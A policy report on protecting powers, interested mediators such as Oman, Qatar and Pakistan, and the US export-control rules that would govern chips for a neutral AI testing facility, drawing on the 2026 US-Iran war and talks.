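The *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, which almost every state has joined, contains the rules. Under Article 45, a mandate normally begins like this:

1. Two states break off relations, or one recalls its mission. The host must protect the empty embassy, its property and its archives, even in a war.
2. The departing state asks a third state to take custody of the embassy and to protect its interests and citizens.
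3. The host decides whether it accepts that third state.
4. The protecting power takes over the building and files, and deals with the host's foreign ministry on the absent state's behalf.

Article 46 covers a state that has no embassy in the host country, whether or not it ever had one. Another state may temporarily protect the absent state's interests if the host consents beforehand.

The host's consent can be hard to get. Switzerland signed an agreement to represent the United States in Venezuela, but was still waiting for approval from Nicolás Maduro's government when Swissinfo published *Need a diplomatic messenger?* Even when states are willing, arranging a mandate takes time. The United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980, and Switzerland formally accepted the mandate in May (Welti 2026, *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran*). Mexico and Ecuador had no protecting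 power for about two months in 2024.

A protecting power works through its own embassy, so it has an embassy's legal protections. It may send messages in code, the host may not open its diplomatic bags, and other countries must let those bags through. But it needs the host's consent to install a radio transmitter. Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* calls the transmitter rule probably the most controversial issue at the 1961 conference, because some governments feared that embassies would broadcast propaganda.

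The protecting power and the two hostile states decide how much the mandate covers. Swiss officials in Tehran handle passport applications and help Americans in trouble. Switzerland also represents Iran in Canada, but without consular services, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*. The two hostile states can choose different protecting powers. Switzerland represents the United States in Tehran, while Pakistan represents Iran in Washington.

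### Interests sections

In 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence. Nine African countries broke off relations with Britain because they thought it had done too little to stop this. The protecting powers then declared the British diplomats to be members of their own embassies. The diplomats kept their immunity and could go on working in their old buildings. This arrangement became known as an interests section.

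Other governments soon copied the idea. After the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Arab states that had broken off relations with the United States let American diplomats stay under other countries' protection, and Israel let Soviet diplomats stay as a section of the Finnish embassy. Russia and Georgia have used the same method since 2009, with their own staff working in each other's capitals under Swiss protection.

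An interests section staffed by a country's own diplomats keeps experts in place and gives each government a reason to treat the other's diplomats well. Denza describes diplomats abroad as "in a sense hostages", because a state that mistreats them can expect its own diplomats to be mistreated in return. That restraint is lost if both sides close their embassies completely. The American interests section in Tehran has Swiss staff, so Iran has no American diplomats to mistreat, but the United States has nobody there who could explain a technical matter.

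### The separate role in wartime

Under the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, protecting powers are also meant to watch over a warring state's people in enemy hands. Each warring state is supposed to appoint a neutral state for this job, with the enemy's consent.

A protecting power's representatives have much stronger powers than an ordinary consul. They may visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and talk to them without witnesses. The detaining state may stop the visits only temporarily and for imperative military necessity. It must give the protecting power three weeks' notice before trying a prisoner of war and wait at least six months before carrying out a death sentence.

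The practice is older than these treaties. When war broke out between France and the German states in 1870, the American minister in Paris, Elihu Washburne, raised the American flag over the North German embassy, moved its archives to his own offices and arranged for 30,000 Germans to leave. Between 1914 and 1917, the United States took on 54 mandates, including some for Britain and France and others for Germany and Austria-Hungary. When it entered the war, it had to pass them to smaller neutrals, mainly the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland.

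Switzerland's 219 mandates in the Second World War covered 35 states, including major powers on both sides. But about 70 percent of prisoners of war lost their protecting power, because their government no longer existed or other states disputed its legitimacy. The 1949 Geneva Conventions therefore required the detaining state to find a substitute, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

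### Why governments stopped appointing wartime protectors

Warring states have appointed protecting powers under the conventions only a handful of times since 1949. Britain and France had them in the Suez crisis of 1956, but Israel did not. When India seized the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961, a state that already had a diplomatic mandate was also allowed to act under the conventions. Switzerland had a role in the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. In the Falklands War of 1982, Switzerland acted for Britain and Brazil for Argentina, though lawyers disagree about whether these were formal appointments under the conventions. The ICRC writes that governments have not used the system in recent years and have come to recognize the ICRC as the substitute.

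There are several likely reasons for this:

- *Recognition*: to appoint a protecting power is to treat the enemy as a state. In Korea and Vietnam, rival governments each claimed to rule the whole country.
- *Denial*: a government that avoids the word "war" may not want to use an institution designed for one.
- *Continuing relations*: some states fight without closing their embassies and see no need for a go-between.
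- *An easier alternative*: the ICRC has trained delegates and does not represent either side, so governments can accept it more easily than another state.

Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the conventions, was meant to remove some of these obstacles. Under the protocol, appointing a protecting power does not change either side's legal status. The ICRC may also ask each side for a list of at least five acceptable states and then approach any state on both lists. China has joined the protocol, but the United States and Iran have not. The ICRC also needs consent to act, and Russia has given it only limited access to Ukrainian prisoners.

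Governments have continued to use the diplomatic kind of mandate. Switzerland held 24 in 1973, according to Swissinfo, and it has taken on several new ones since 2018. The host state concedes less under these mandates, because it can let a protecting power process passports without letting foreigners question its prisoners in private.

### Russia's refusal in 2022

Ukraine broke off relations with Russia on the day of the invasion, 24 February 2022. In August the Swiss foreign ministry confirmed that Ukraine wanted Switzerland to represent it in Moscow. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman, Ivan Nechaev, replied that Switzerland had joined illegal Western sanctions and was no longer neutral, so it could neither mediate nor represent Ukraine's interests.

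Russia was within its rights to refuse Switzerland. Article 45 requires a protecting power to be "acceptable to the receiving State", and that state does not need a good reason to refuse. The article also does not require the protecting power to be neutral, so Russia could have accepted Switzerland while still complaining about the sanctions.

Switzerland still represented Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia, according to the FDFA's list of mandates, last updated in December 2024. Russia's claim that sanctions disqualify Switzerland is therefore hard to take as a general principle. More likely, Russia kept the Georgian arrangement because it would have lost its own office in Tbilisi by ending it. The Ukrainian mandate would mainly have helped Ukrainians in Russia. It also seems to be easier to keep an existing mandate through a crisis than to start a new one.

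### The Swiss line between Washington and Tehran

Most of what passes through the Swiss channel stays secret, but a few messages have become public. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. The Wall Street Journal reported that within hours an encrypted American fax urging Iran not to escalate reached the Swiss embassy in Tehran, and that the Swiss ambassador delivered it by hand to Iran's foreign minister. Over the next few days, the two governments exchanged further messages that were calmer than their public statements. Welti, who once ran the channel, believes the channel helped contain the crisis, though he writes that he can only assume what the messages said.

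In April 2024, while Iran was attacking Israel with drones and missiles, it told Washington through the Swiss that it would do nothing further after that attack, according to a senior American official. In both cases the channel carried a short political message about what a government intended to do next. Neither case proves that the channel prevented a war, since both governments may already have wanted to stop.

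The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 was a harder test. The Swiss had by then cut their embassy staff in Tehran from 14 to 10. Two days after the attack, the foreign ministry said the channel was "available to both parties and operates in both directions", according to Reuters' *US-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says* (2026). On 11 March the ambassador and the last five Swiss employees left Iran by land. The ministry said it could carry out the mandate from anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains ‘open line’ between US and Iran*. This is plausible for messages, because the United States and Iran both have embassies in Bern, but much less plausible for visits to prisoners.

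A small team returned in April, after the ceasefire and with the agreement of both governments. It could not yet provide consular services, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland begins gradual reopening of embassy in Iran*. Americans in Iran therefore had no Swiss diplomats in the country for about six weeks, including during the heaviest fighting.

It is unclear whether anyone used the channel during that time. In an interview reported in Oman Observer's *War risks becoming unpredictable, Swiss FM*, the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that neither side had ended the arrangement but that "currently, it does not apply", because the two countries were communicating by force of arms. This is consistent with his ministry's statements if the channel was open but carried few or no messages. The ministry does not comment on specific activities under the mandate, according to the FDFA's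 *Situation in the Middle East* (2026), and it has not disclosed any wartime message.

Other countries handled the negotiations. Oman mediated the last talks before the war, in Geneva, and Pakistan and Qatar mediated afterwards. When American and Iranian delegations met at the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock on 21 June, Switzerland described itself only as a facilitator. The mediators announced a high-level committee and a plan to reach a final agreement within 60 days, according to the FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026). Some Swiss media dismissed Switzerland's role as little more than providing the hotel, which Swissinfo's *The value of headlines* calls short-sighted.

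This division of work has a precedent. Denza notes that Switzerland already had its mandate when Algeria brokered the release of the American hostages in Tehran. Cassis argued at Bürgenstock that the talks came to Switzerland because of trust built during its long mandate. He had an interest in saying so, but the two governments and both mediators did propose the site.

Swiss politicians disagree about whether the mandate is worth keeping. In Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026), the Social Democratic senator Franziska Roth blames the mandate for Switzerland's soft treatment of the Iranian government, including its refusal to adopt some EU sanctions. Roland Rino Büchel of the Swiss People's Party wants to keep the channel but says the work is mostly consular. A host that agreed to protect American or Chinese interests in a crisis would face similar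 pressure at home, because it would have a reason to avoid offending either government.

### What could carry over to AI

No AI agreement has yet involved a protecting power, so any use for one is an inference from this record. The United States and China still have embassies in each other's capitals, and they agreed in September 2026 to set up their own channel for AI incidents. A protecting power would matter if they broke off relations, perhaps in a war over Taiwan, and that channel closed too.

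**Incident messages.** If the United States and China broke off diplomatic relations, Washington could send a coded message about an AI incident to Bern, and the Swiss ambassador in Beijing could take it to the foreign ministry. Chinese officials would know that the message really came from the American government, which is valuable when AI systems can imitate voices and forge documents. They might still doubt its contents, as they might with a direct line. The two governments could make such messages more useful by agreeing in advance on what to include, such as which system was involved and whether the company had shut it down.

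**Sealed records.** A protecting power can already keep an absent state's embassy archives, which are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". In principle, it could also hold a sealed copy of the records from an AI incident until both governments agreed to open it. The 1961 convention protects only the mission's archives, so a company's server logs would need a separate agreement. The protecting power could show that nobody had opened the package since it arrived, but not that the records were complete or genuine when they were sealed.

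Helping detained researchers is the use closest to what protecting powers do now. Iran arrested Xiyue Wang, an American doctoral student, in 2016 and convicted him of spying. Swiss diplomats visited him in prison, and in 2019 the United States exchanged an Iranian scientist for him in Zurich. If China or the United States arrested an AI engineer during a crisis, the engineer could need the same help.

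A protecting power cannot always get access to detainees. Iran does not recognize dual nationality and consistently denies Swiss diplomats access to Americans who are also Iranian citizens. China does not recognize dual nationality either, so it could refuse visits to a Chinese-born engineer with an American passport. A protecting power also cannot visit someone the host denies holding. The former FBI agent Robert Levinson disappeared on the Iranian island of Kish in 2007. That December, his wife appeared with Welti, then the Swiss ambassador, at the embassy in Tehran and said her trip had given her no answers.

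A protecting power's role would not extend to technical inspection. Diplomats may travel freely except in areas that the host government has closed for national security, and a government would probably close any important data centre. The Geneva Conventions let a protecting power visit people but do not provide for inspecting computers. When Russia and Georgia wanted a neutral check on goods crossing their disputed border, the Swiss mandates were not enough. The two governments signed a separate agreement in 2011, with Swiss mediation, and gave the job to a private company. The company did not have contracts with both governments until 2018.

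The channel is also too slow for some AI incidents. A delay of hours was acceptable in 2020 because officials in Tehran were still deciding how to respond. An AI agent spreading through a power company's computers could do serious damage in minutes, so engineers on each side would need to talk directly. A protecting power could help afterwards, when the governments are deciding whether to treat the damage as an attack.

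Neither government could count on the other's consent once a crisis had begun. In peacetime, they could reduce this risk by exchanging lists of acceptable states, which Protocol I suggests for wars, and by agreeing on the protecting power's AI duties. The 1961 convention would still allow either to withdraw its consent. But the Russian mandates in Georgia suggest that a government is less likely to end an arrangement that also benefits it, so the arrangement would be more likely to last if both countries had citizens and an office to protect.

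## When do rivals turn to Oman, Qatar or Norway?

A protecting power delivers messages but usually leaves the bargaining to others. Hostile governments have often chosen a mediator with interests of its own, because it could reach people they could not or influence one of the parties. Norway brokered talks between Israel and the Palestinians, Qatar between the United States and the Taliban, and Oman and Pakistan between the United States and Iran. All four states helped produce agreements, but several of these agreements broke down, including the one meant to end the US-Iran war in June 2026.

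### Why an interested state can be useful

Zartman and Touval (1985) argue in *International Mediation* that governments choose a mediator for the outcome they expect it to get them, and that the mediator need not be impartial. In 1980 the United States accepted Algeria as a go-between with Iran because Algerian diplomats could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. Algeria seems to have hoped for American goodwill in return, since the United States was supporting Morocco, Algeria's adversary, in the Western Sahara. Small and medium-sized states have few other ways to raise their standing, and offering to mediate can also spare them from taking sides.

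Zartman and Touval describe three roles:

- A *communicator* carries messages, including concessions that a government cannot make openly without looking weak.
- A *formulator* thinks of terms that the parties have not considered.
- A *manipulator* uses its own power to push them towards an agreement.

Zartman and Touval found that a mediator's leverage comes mostly from the parties' own need for a way out, which the mediator can point out but not create. A mediator can also influence the parties by offering or withholding aid, or by threatening to shift its support from one to the other. Being close to one party helps if the mediator can get that party to accept terms. Pakistan let the Soviet Union mediate with India in 1966, although Moscow was India's friend, partly because Moscow could bring India into an agreement.

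These conclusions come largely from cases where mediation succeeded. Those cases show that a biased mediator can succeed, but not that an impartial one would have done worse.

### Kydd's model of a believable warning

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, makes the stronger claim that some kinds of mediation require bias. He starts with two warnings. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, and the ruler replied that it would not. In 1999, when NATO was preparing to invade, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin took a warning to Belgrade, and Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's terms. The Argentines had reason to think Haig was exaggerating because he sympathized with Britain, whereas Russia sided with Serbia and had no motive to exaggerate. Kydd acknowledges a rival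 explanation, in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

His model shows why a mediator who wants only peace has the same problem as Haig. The example below uses the values from his illustrations, multiplied by 100.

Two states dispute something worth 100 points. The mediator is advising one of them, the listener, which holds 60 of the points. The listener expects that a war would leave it with 40 and do it damage worth another 30. The damage to the opponent is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 40. If it is below 20, the opponent is resolute and would rather fight than keep its present 40 points. If it is higher, the opponent is weak and will back down. The mediator has its own information about whether the opponent is resolute or weak, which is right 60 percent of the time.

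A listener will offer the opponent 50 points if it believes the opponent is probably weak, and about 58 if it believes the opponent is probably resolute. The table shows what happens if the listener believes the mediator. Either mediator loses 30 points if there is a war, and the one who favours the listener also counts each point the listener keeps as its own.

| What the mediator has learned | What it tells the listener | Risk of war | Payoff if it wants only peace | Payoff if it favours the listener |
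|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent is probably weak | "Weak" (honest) | 20% | −6.0 | 42.0 |
| Opponent is probably weak | "Resolute" (a lie) | 3% | −1.0 | 40.6 |
| Opponent is probably resolute | "Resolute" (honest) | 5% | −1.5 | 40.1 |
| Opponent is probably resolute | "Weak" (a lie) | 30% | −9.0 | 38.0 |

A mediator who wants only peace always does better by calling the opponent resolute. The listener can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning and offers 55 points, as it would without a mediator. A mediator who favours the listener does better by telling the truth in both situations, so the listener can believe it. This requires a fairly strong bias, and with these figures the mediator must value each point the listener keeps at about 0.8 to 1.4 of its own. A mediator below that range still lies to keep the peace, and one above it hides real dangers to prevent concessions.

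An honest mediator does not always make war less likely. In this example, the overall risk is 12.5 percent with or without mediation, although Kydd writes that mediation in his model reduces the likelihood of conflict. An honest warning lowers the risk, but an honest report of weakness raises it by the same amount because the listener then offers less. Honest advice lowers the overall risk if the listener would otherwise have conceded nothing. For example, if the opponent's costs could be as high as 80, it cuts the risk from 25 to about 21 percent.

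The mediator also needs information that the parties did not give it. Each side wants to appear resolute, so it will bluff to a mediator as readily as to its opponent. Kydd suggests that this makes good mediators rare, because a state close enough to one side to know its intentions may also share its aims.

### Do biased mediators do better?

In *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* (2008), Zartman complained that game theorists had rediscovered the usefulness of bias without reading a literature some thirty years old. A later model, *Biased Mediation*, disputes Kydd's result. In this model, the parties accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too strong, and that mediator then does as well as an unbiased one.

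Tests on past conflicts also disagree. Christopher Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that the state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits the idea that mediators get concessions from their friends. But many of these mediators were great powers, which could bribe or threaten an ally as well as give it information.

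Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, reports that mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements in civil wars from 1989 to 2003. Unlike Kydd, he argues that a government fears rebels will misuse any power it gives them, and that a mediator on its own side can reassure it. This finding may not apply to the United States and China, since both are recognized governments with large armed forces.

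Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediation is relatively ineffective, and that third parties likely to resolve a dispute tend not to step in. If he is right, the record may contain too few impartial mediators to compare them fairly with biased ones.

*Leanings and Dealings* examined every civil war that an international organization tried to mediate between 1975 and 2004. Organizations did better when their members supported both sides than when their members had no stake. If this holds for disputes between states, an AI body that included friends of both Washington and Beijing might mediate better than one made up only of uninvolved countries.

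### Norway, Oman and Qatar

Norway had contacts with both Israel's Labour Party and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). In January 1993 two Israeli academics met PLO officials at a country house near the Norwegian town of Sarpsborg. The research institute Fafo provided cover, and Israel could have disowned the academics if the meeting had leaked. Israeli officials joined that spring, while public talks in Washington made little progress. The two sides initialled an agreement in Oslo in August and signed it at the White House in September. Norway gained a reputation as a peacemaker and better access to larger governments, but it had no means of pressing Israel. The historian Hilde Henriksen Waage has argued that Norway therefore worked largely on Israel's terms.

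According to Svensson, the Oslo talks achieved a breakthrough that created the Palestinian Authority but did not change the underlying conflict. He contrasts them with Sweden's mediation in the late 1980s between the PLO and the United States, Israel's main supporter. Many people now regard Sweden's mediation as the more lasting achievement, because it turned the United States from a supporter of one side into a broker. Norway's later experience in Sri Lanka shows how hard it is to seem neutral between unequal parties. Norway helped the Tamil Tigers, a rebel group, take part in peace talks, and people then saw it as favouring the rebels.

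Oman faces Iran across the Strait of Hormuz, so a war there would threaten its trade and security. It had proved useful by helping to free three American hikers from Iranian prisons by 2011. In July 2012 American and Iranian officials met secretly in Muscat, the Omani capital, and a more senior American team followed in March 2013. Contacts sped up after Iran elected a new president that June. In November Iran and six powers signed an interim nuclear agreement in Geneva, and the press revealed the Omani channel only then. Secrecy let both governments find out whether a deal was possible before they had to defend the attempt at home.

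Qatar has worked more openly, letting armed groups live in its capital. Taliban representatives opened an office in Doha in 2013, and the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban there in February 2020. The Afghan government was not a party to it, and the Taliban overthrew that government in August 2021. Leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas have been based in Doha since 2012, which gave Qatar a central part in the Gaza truces of November 2023 and January 2025. Mediation benefits Qatar, a small country with large gas reserves and powerful neighbours, by making it useful to the United States, which already has its largest Middle Eastern base there.

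On 9 September 2025, Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha who were meeting to discuss an American ceasefire proposal. Neither the base nor Qatar's mediation prevented the attack. The leaders survived, but the strike killed five other Hamas members and a Qatari security officer. Israel's prime minister apologized later that month, and Qatar helped to mediate the ceasefire that began in October. The attack showed that a party to a war may target the other side's negotiators even in a third country. An AI body would need to consider this if its staff included specialists whom a government wanted dead or captured.

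### The 2026 test

On 26 February 2026, American and Iranian delegations met in Geneva, with Oman mediating and Switzerland hosting. The meeting, the second round there that month, ended without an agreement. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states, including Oman and Qatar, and Qatar refused to mediate while under attack, according to Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (2026).

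Pakistan became the main mediator. It borders Iran, represents Iranian interests in Washington and had condemned the attack, but it had working contacts with the Trump administration. In an interview reported by the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, Pakistani foreign minister Ishaq Dar said that Iran and the United States talked for 21 hours in Islamabad on 10 and 11 April, and that these were their first face-to-face negotiations in 47 years. The last claim is wrong, since their foreign ministers negotiated in person over Iran's nuclear programme from 2013 to 2015.

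By June Qatar was mediating again. On 11 June the United States and Iran were striking each other, Qatari mediators were stuck on a plane in Tehran, and Trump was threatening to hit Iran very hard that night. The emir of Qatar phoned Trump and told him a deal was close, according to Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) in *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal*. Trump called off the strikes. This account comes from anonymous officials and a diplomat, several of them from Pakistan, who had reason to present the mediators favourably.

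On 18 June the two presidents signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding remotely. Three days later delegations from the United States, Iran, Pakistan and Qatar met at Bürgenstock to work out the details. The mediators announced a 60-day plan for a final deal and a "de-confliction cell" involving Lebanon, which Pakistan and Qatar would help run, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran, US agree on roadmap to final deal within 60 days* (2026). US Vice President JD Vance said Washington had suspended sanctions on Iranian oil. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Says to Oversee Hormuz as Swiss Talks Conclude* (2026) reports that the sides had still not settled Iran's nuclear programme or control of the Strait of Hormuz.

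Switzerland provided a secure place to meet, but the presidents had signed the memorandum before the Bürgenstock meeting began. The brokers contributed more by carrying proposals during the fighting, keeping negotiations going after the April talks, and possibly stopping the strikes of 11 June. The emir's call partly fits Kydd's argument, because he was an American ally advising restraint. But he said a deal was near, not that Iran would fight, and he had his own reason to want peace because Iran had been attacking his country.

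Only the United States and Iran could decide whether to keep the agreement, and fighting resumed in July. Talks on a final deal stalled over security guarantees and navigation in the strait, according to UA.News' *Pakistan continues efforts to bring US and Iran back to talks*. Each side accused the other of breaking the truce. In late November, Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said in an interview that Iran and the United States were exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. When Pakistan's prime minister met Iran's president in Tehran in early December, there was still no settlement. Iran was demanding sanctions relief, the release of its frozen money and an end to the American naval blockade before it would reopen the strait, according to Arab News' *Pakistan’s PM and Iranian president meet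 in Tehran*.

The February talks had an experienced mediator and a neutral venue, and the June talks had two active mediators and a signed text, but neither arrangement survived once a party preferred to use force.

### Could a Gulf state broker AI talks?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), the host of the 2028 AI summit, and its Gulf neighbours have a larger stake in AI than most possible brokers. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, involving OpenAI and other American companies. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also plan large data centres. All three countries need American permission to import the best chips. Their state funds also invest in AI companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic.

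The Gulf states have money, land and electricity that AI companies want, so they could pay for a shared testing site or promise computing power to governments that joined an agreement. Zartman and Touval call such offers side payments, and they can help when talks get stuck. A Gulf government would also have a strong reason to prevent a crisis in which the United States cut off its supply of chips.

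The same stake makes them poor judges of a test result. If an OpenAI model failed a safety test in Abu Dhabi, a fund owned by the host could lose money. China would also notice that the UAE had already adjusted its policy to suit the United States. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE might still be useful if its ties to the United States helped it secure American concessions, but it needs American chips more than the United States needs its data centres.

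Kydd's argument suggests a narrower role. Suppose Washington doubted that Beijing would retaliate for an AI-enabled cyberattack. American officials might believe a warning from the UAE, since it would not want to push the United States into needless concessions. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a similar UAE warning about American intentions. They might believe Pakistan, which is close to China and carried secret messages between Beijing and Washington before Henry Kissinger's 1971 visit, but Pakistan would still need its own information about what the Americans intended.

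The same problem would arise after an AI incident. A go-between that wanted only calm would call an American intrusion into Chinese computers an accident even if it knew otherwise, so Chinese officials would learn more from a state that had some sympathy for China.

It is not publicly known whether any of these states has carried messages about AI between Washington and Beijing. Published accounts of the 2026 US-China agreements mention no go-between, but that does not rule one out, since the Omani channel to Iran stayed out of the press for more than a year. A government that volunteers to mediate may struggle, because *Dispute or Mediator?* finds that mediation fails more often when a third party starts it than when the belligerents propose it.

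A permanent AI facility in the Gulf would carry risks that a round of talks does not. Mediators can step back during a missile attack, as Qatar's did in March 2026, and return when the fighting slows, but a data centre holding tested models cannot be moved. A host under attack might also need to divert the facility's electricity and guards to other uses.

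## Can a neutral state obtain the chips for an AI testing facility?

Switzerland, Austria or Singapore could probably get enough chips for a small AI testing facility if the United States agreed. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and American law still applies to the chips after they leave the country, even if the host grants customs exemptions. Switzerland and Austria can currently import the chips fairly freely, while most buyers in Singapore have needed a licence since November 2026. In all three countries, the United States could still block spare parts, software updates or access to the models the facility was meant to test.

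### How American law reaches a building in Geneva

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US export controls on chips. A supplier may need a BIS licence because of where a chip is going, who will own it or what they will do with it.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so export controls that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule therefore covers chips made abroad with American technology or software. These chips remain subject to American export controls even after a foreign company builds them into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

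The controls also apply to re-exports, in which an owner sends a chip on to another country, and to some transfers within a country. An AI body that moved its machines from Geneva to a fallback site in Singapore could need American permission, even if both host governments agreed.

Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The industry association SEMI (2026) lists computer access, training sessions and facility tours among the ways such an export can happen, and notes a similar rule for "deemed reexports" outside the United States. Running a program on a chip does not normally reveal how the chip works. But Chinese engineers would want to check that American machines had no hidden functions, and showing them the design documents or internal software could require a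 licence.

### The Diffusion Rule of 2025

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies were exempt from the limits, about 120 countries faced caps, and adversaries such as China and Russia could not buy the chips. Switzerland, Austria and Singapore were in the middle tier.

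The cap for most middle-tier countries was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, for 2025 to 2027. Some approved companies could import chips outside the cap. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that small orders, such as those from universities and research organizations, needed no licence. Each buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year this way, so a modest testing site could have obtained its chips outside the cap. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

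Neutrality does not explain which countries were in which tier. Ireland, which is militarily neutral, was in the top tier, while Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were not. The Swiss government raised the issue with American officials. Austria had more help, because the European Commission objected on behalf of the 17 EU countries outside the top tier. Singapore also negotiated, and in May 2025 it was discussing access to advanced chips and American tariffs in the same talks. Nvidia also opposed the rule, calling it "unprecedented and misguided".

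The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May. The three possible hosts therefore never lost chips under the rule, but it showed that Washington could classify a friendly country as a risk without consulting that country.

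The withdrawal apparently led some suppliers to believe that they could now sell to Chinese companies' branches in third countries. Quartz (2026) reports that one anonymous person in the chip supply chain gave Reuters an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips moved this way in about a year. In May 2026, BIS stated that a 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China had applied all along, even when the buyer was in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, according to Mondaq (2026).

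### The rules since November 2026

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes two changes that matter for a neutral facility.

Whether advanced chips need a US export licence depends partly on the destination country. Chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need one, because the US government sees a higher risk that someone there will pass them on to China. The United Arab Emirates needs licences too, except for approved companies. Before the change, about 40 countries faced such requirements, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Switzerland and Austria are not among them.

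The new requirement exempts buyers whose parent company is headquartered in the United States, if they meet the reporting rules. An American cloud company could therefore install the chips in Singapore without a licence, but an independent international testing body would need one. The testing body could rent the chips from the American company instead, though China would have good reason to distrust that arrangement.

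The other change concerns remote access. A supplier in any country needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast a chip calculates. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Splitting the machines between linked sites does not avoid the limit.

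The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has. If a Swiss centre bought its machines for university research and later gave Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing, it would need permission. BIS considers each application separately.

It is unclear how the remote-access limit would apply to a shared testing body. The body would have its headquarters in Geneva, not China, and its Chinese evaluators might work for a government institute instead of a company. But if it tested a model for Alibaba, BIS could say the computing was "for" a Chinese company. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by telling a supplier that particular chips carry an unacceptable risk. The founders would need a written ruling before buying anything.

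WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubt about whether BIS has the legal authority to issue the new rule. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would have extended its authority to remote access. A company could cite this history in court to argue that BIS still lacks that authority. The rule is also provisional, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

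Such frequent changes are themselves a problem for a facility that must run for ten years or more. In January 2026 the same administration made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). By March, Fudan University (2026) had described both a draft chip rule with tiered reviews and a programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology to foreign countries.

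### When a model disappears overnight

The end of the weights control does not guarantee foreign testers access to American models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

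The government lifted the order less than three weeks later. In the meantime, security specialists in partner countries had lost tools they used to defend computer systems, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. In the broadcaster SRF's *Anthropic*, the Swiss security researcher Myriam Dunn Cavelty said that Europe and Switzerland had no real alternative to American AI. She said that the Swiss model Apertus and the models of the French company Mistral are not at the same level.

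The episode also worried the government institutes that test AI. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a July meeting in Seoul asked Washington to inform them earlier before taking similar action again. Developers can also withhold access. Anthropic did not give Britain's institute its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A neutral facility could therefore have enough chips but no important models to test.

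### What Beijing can withhold

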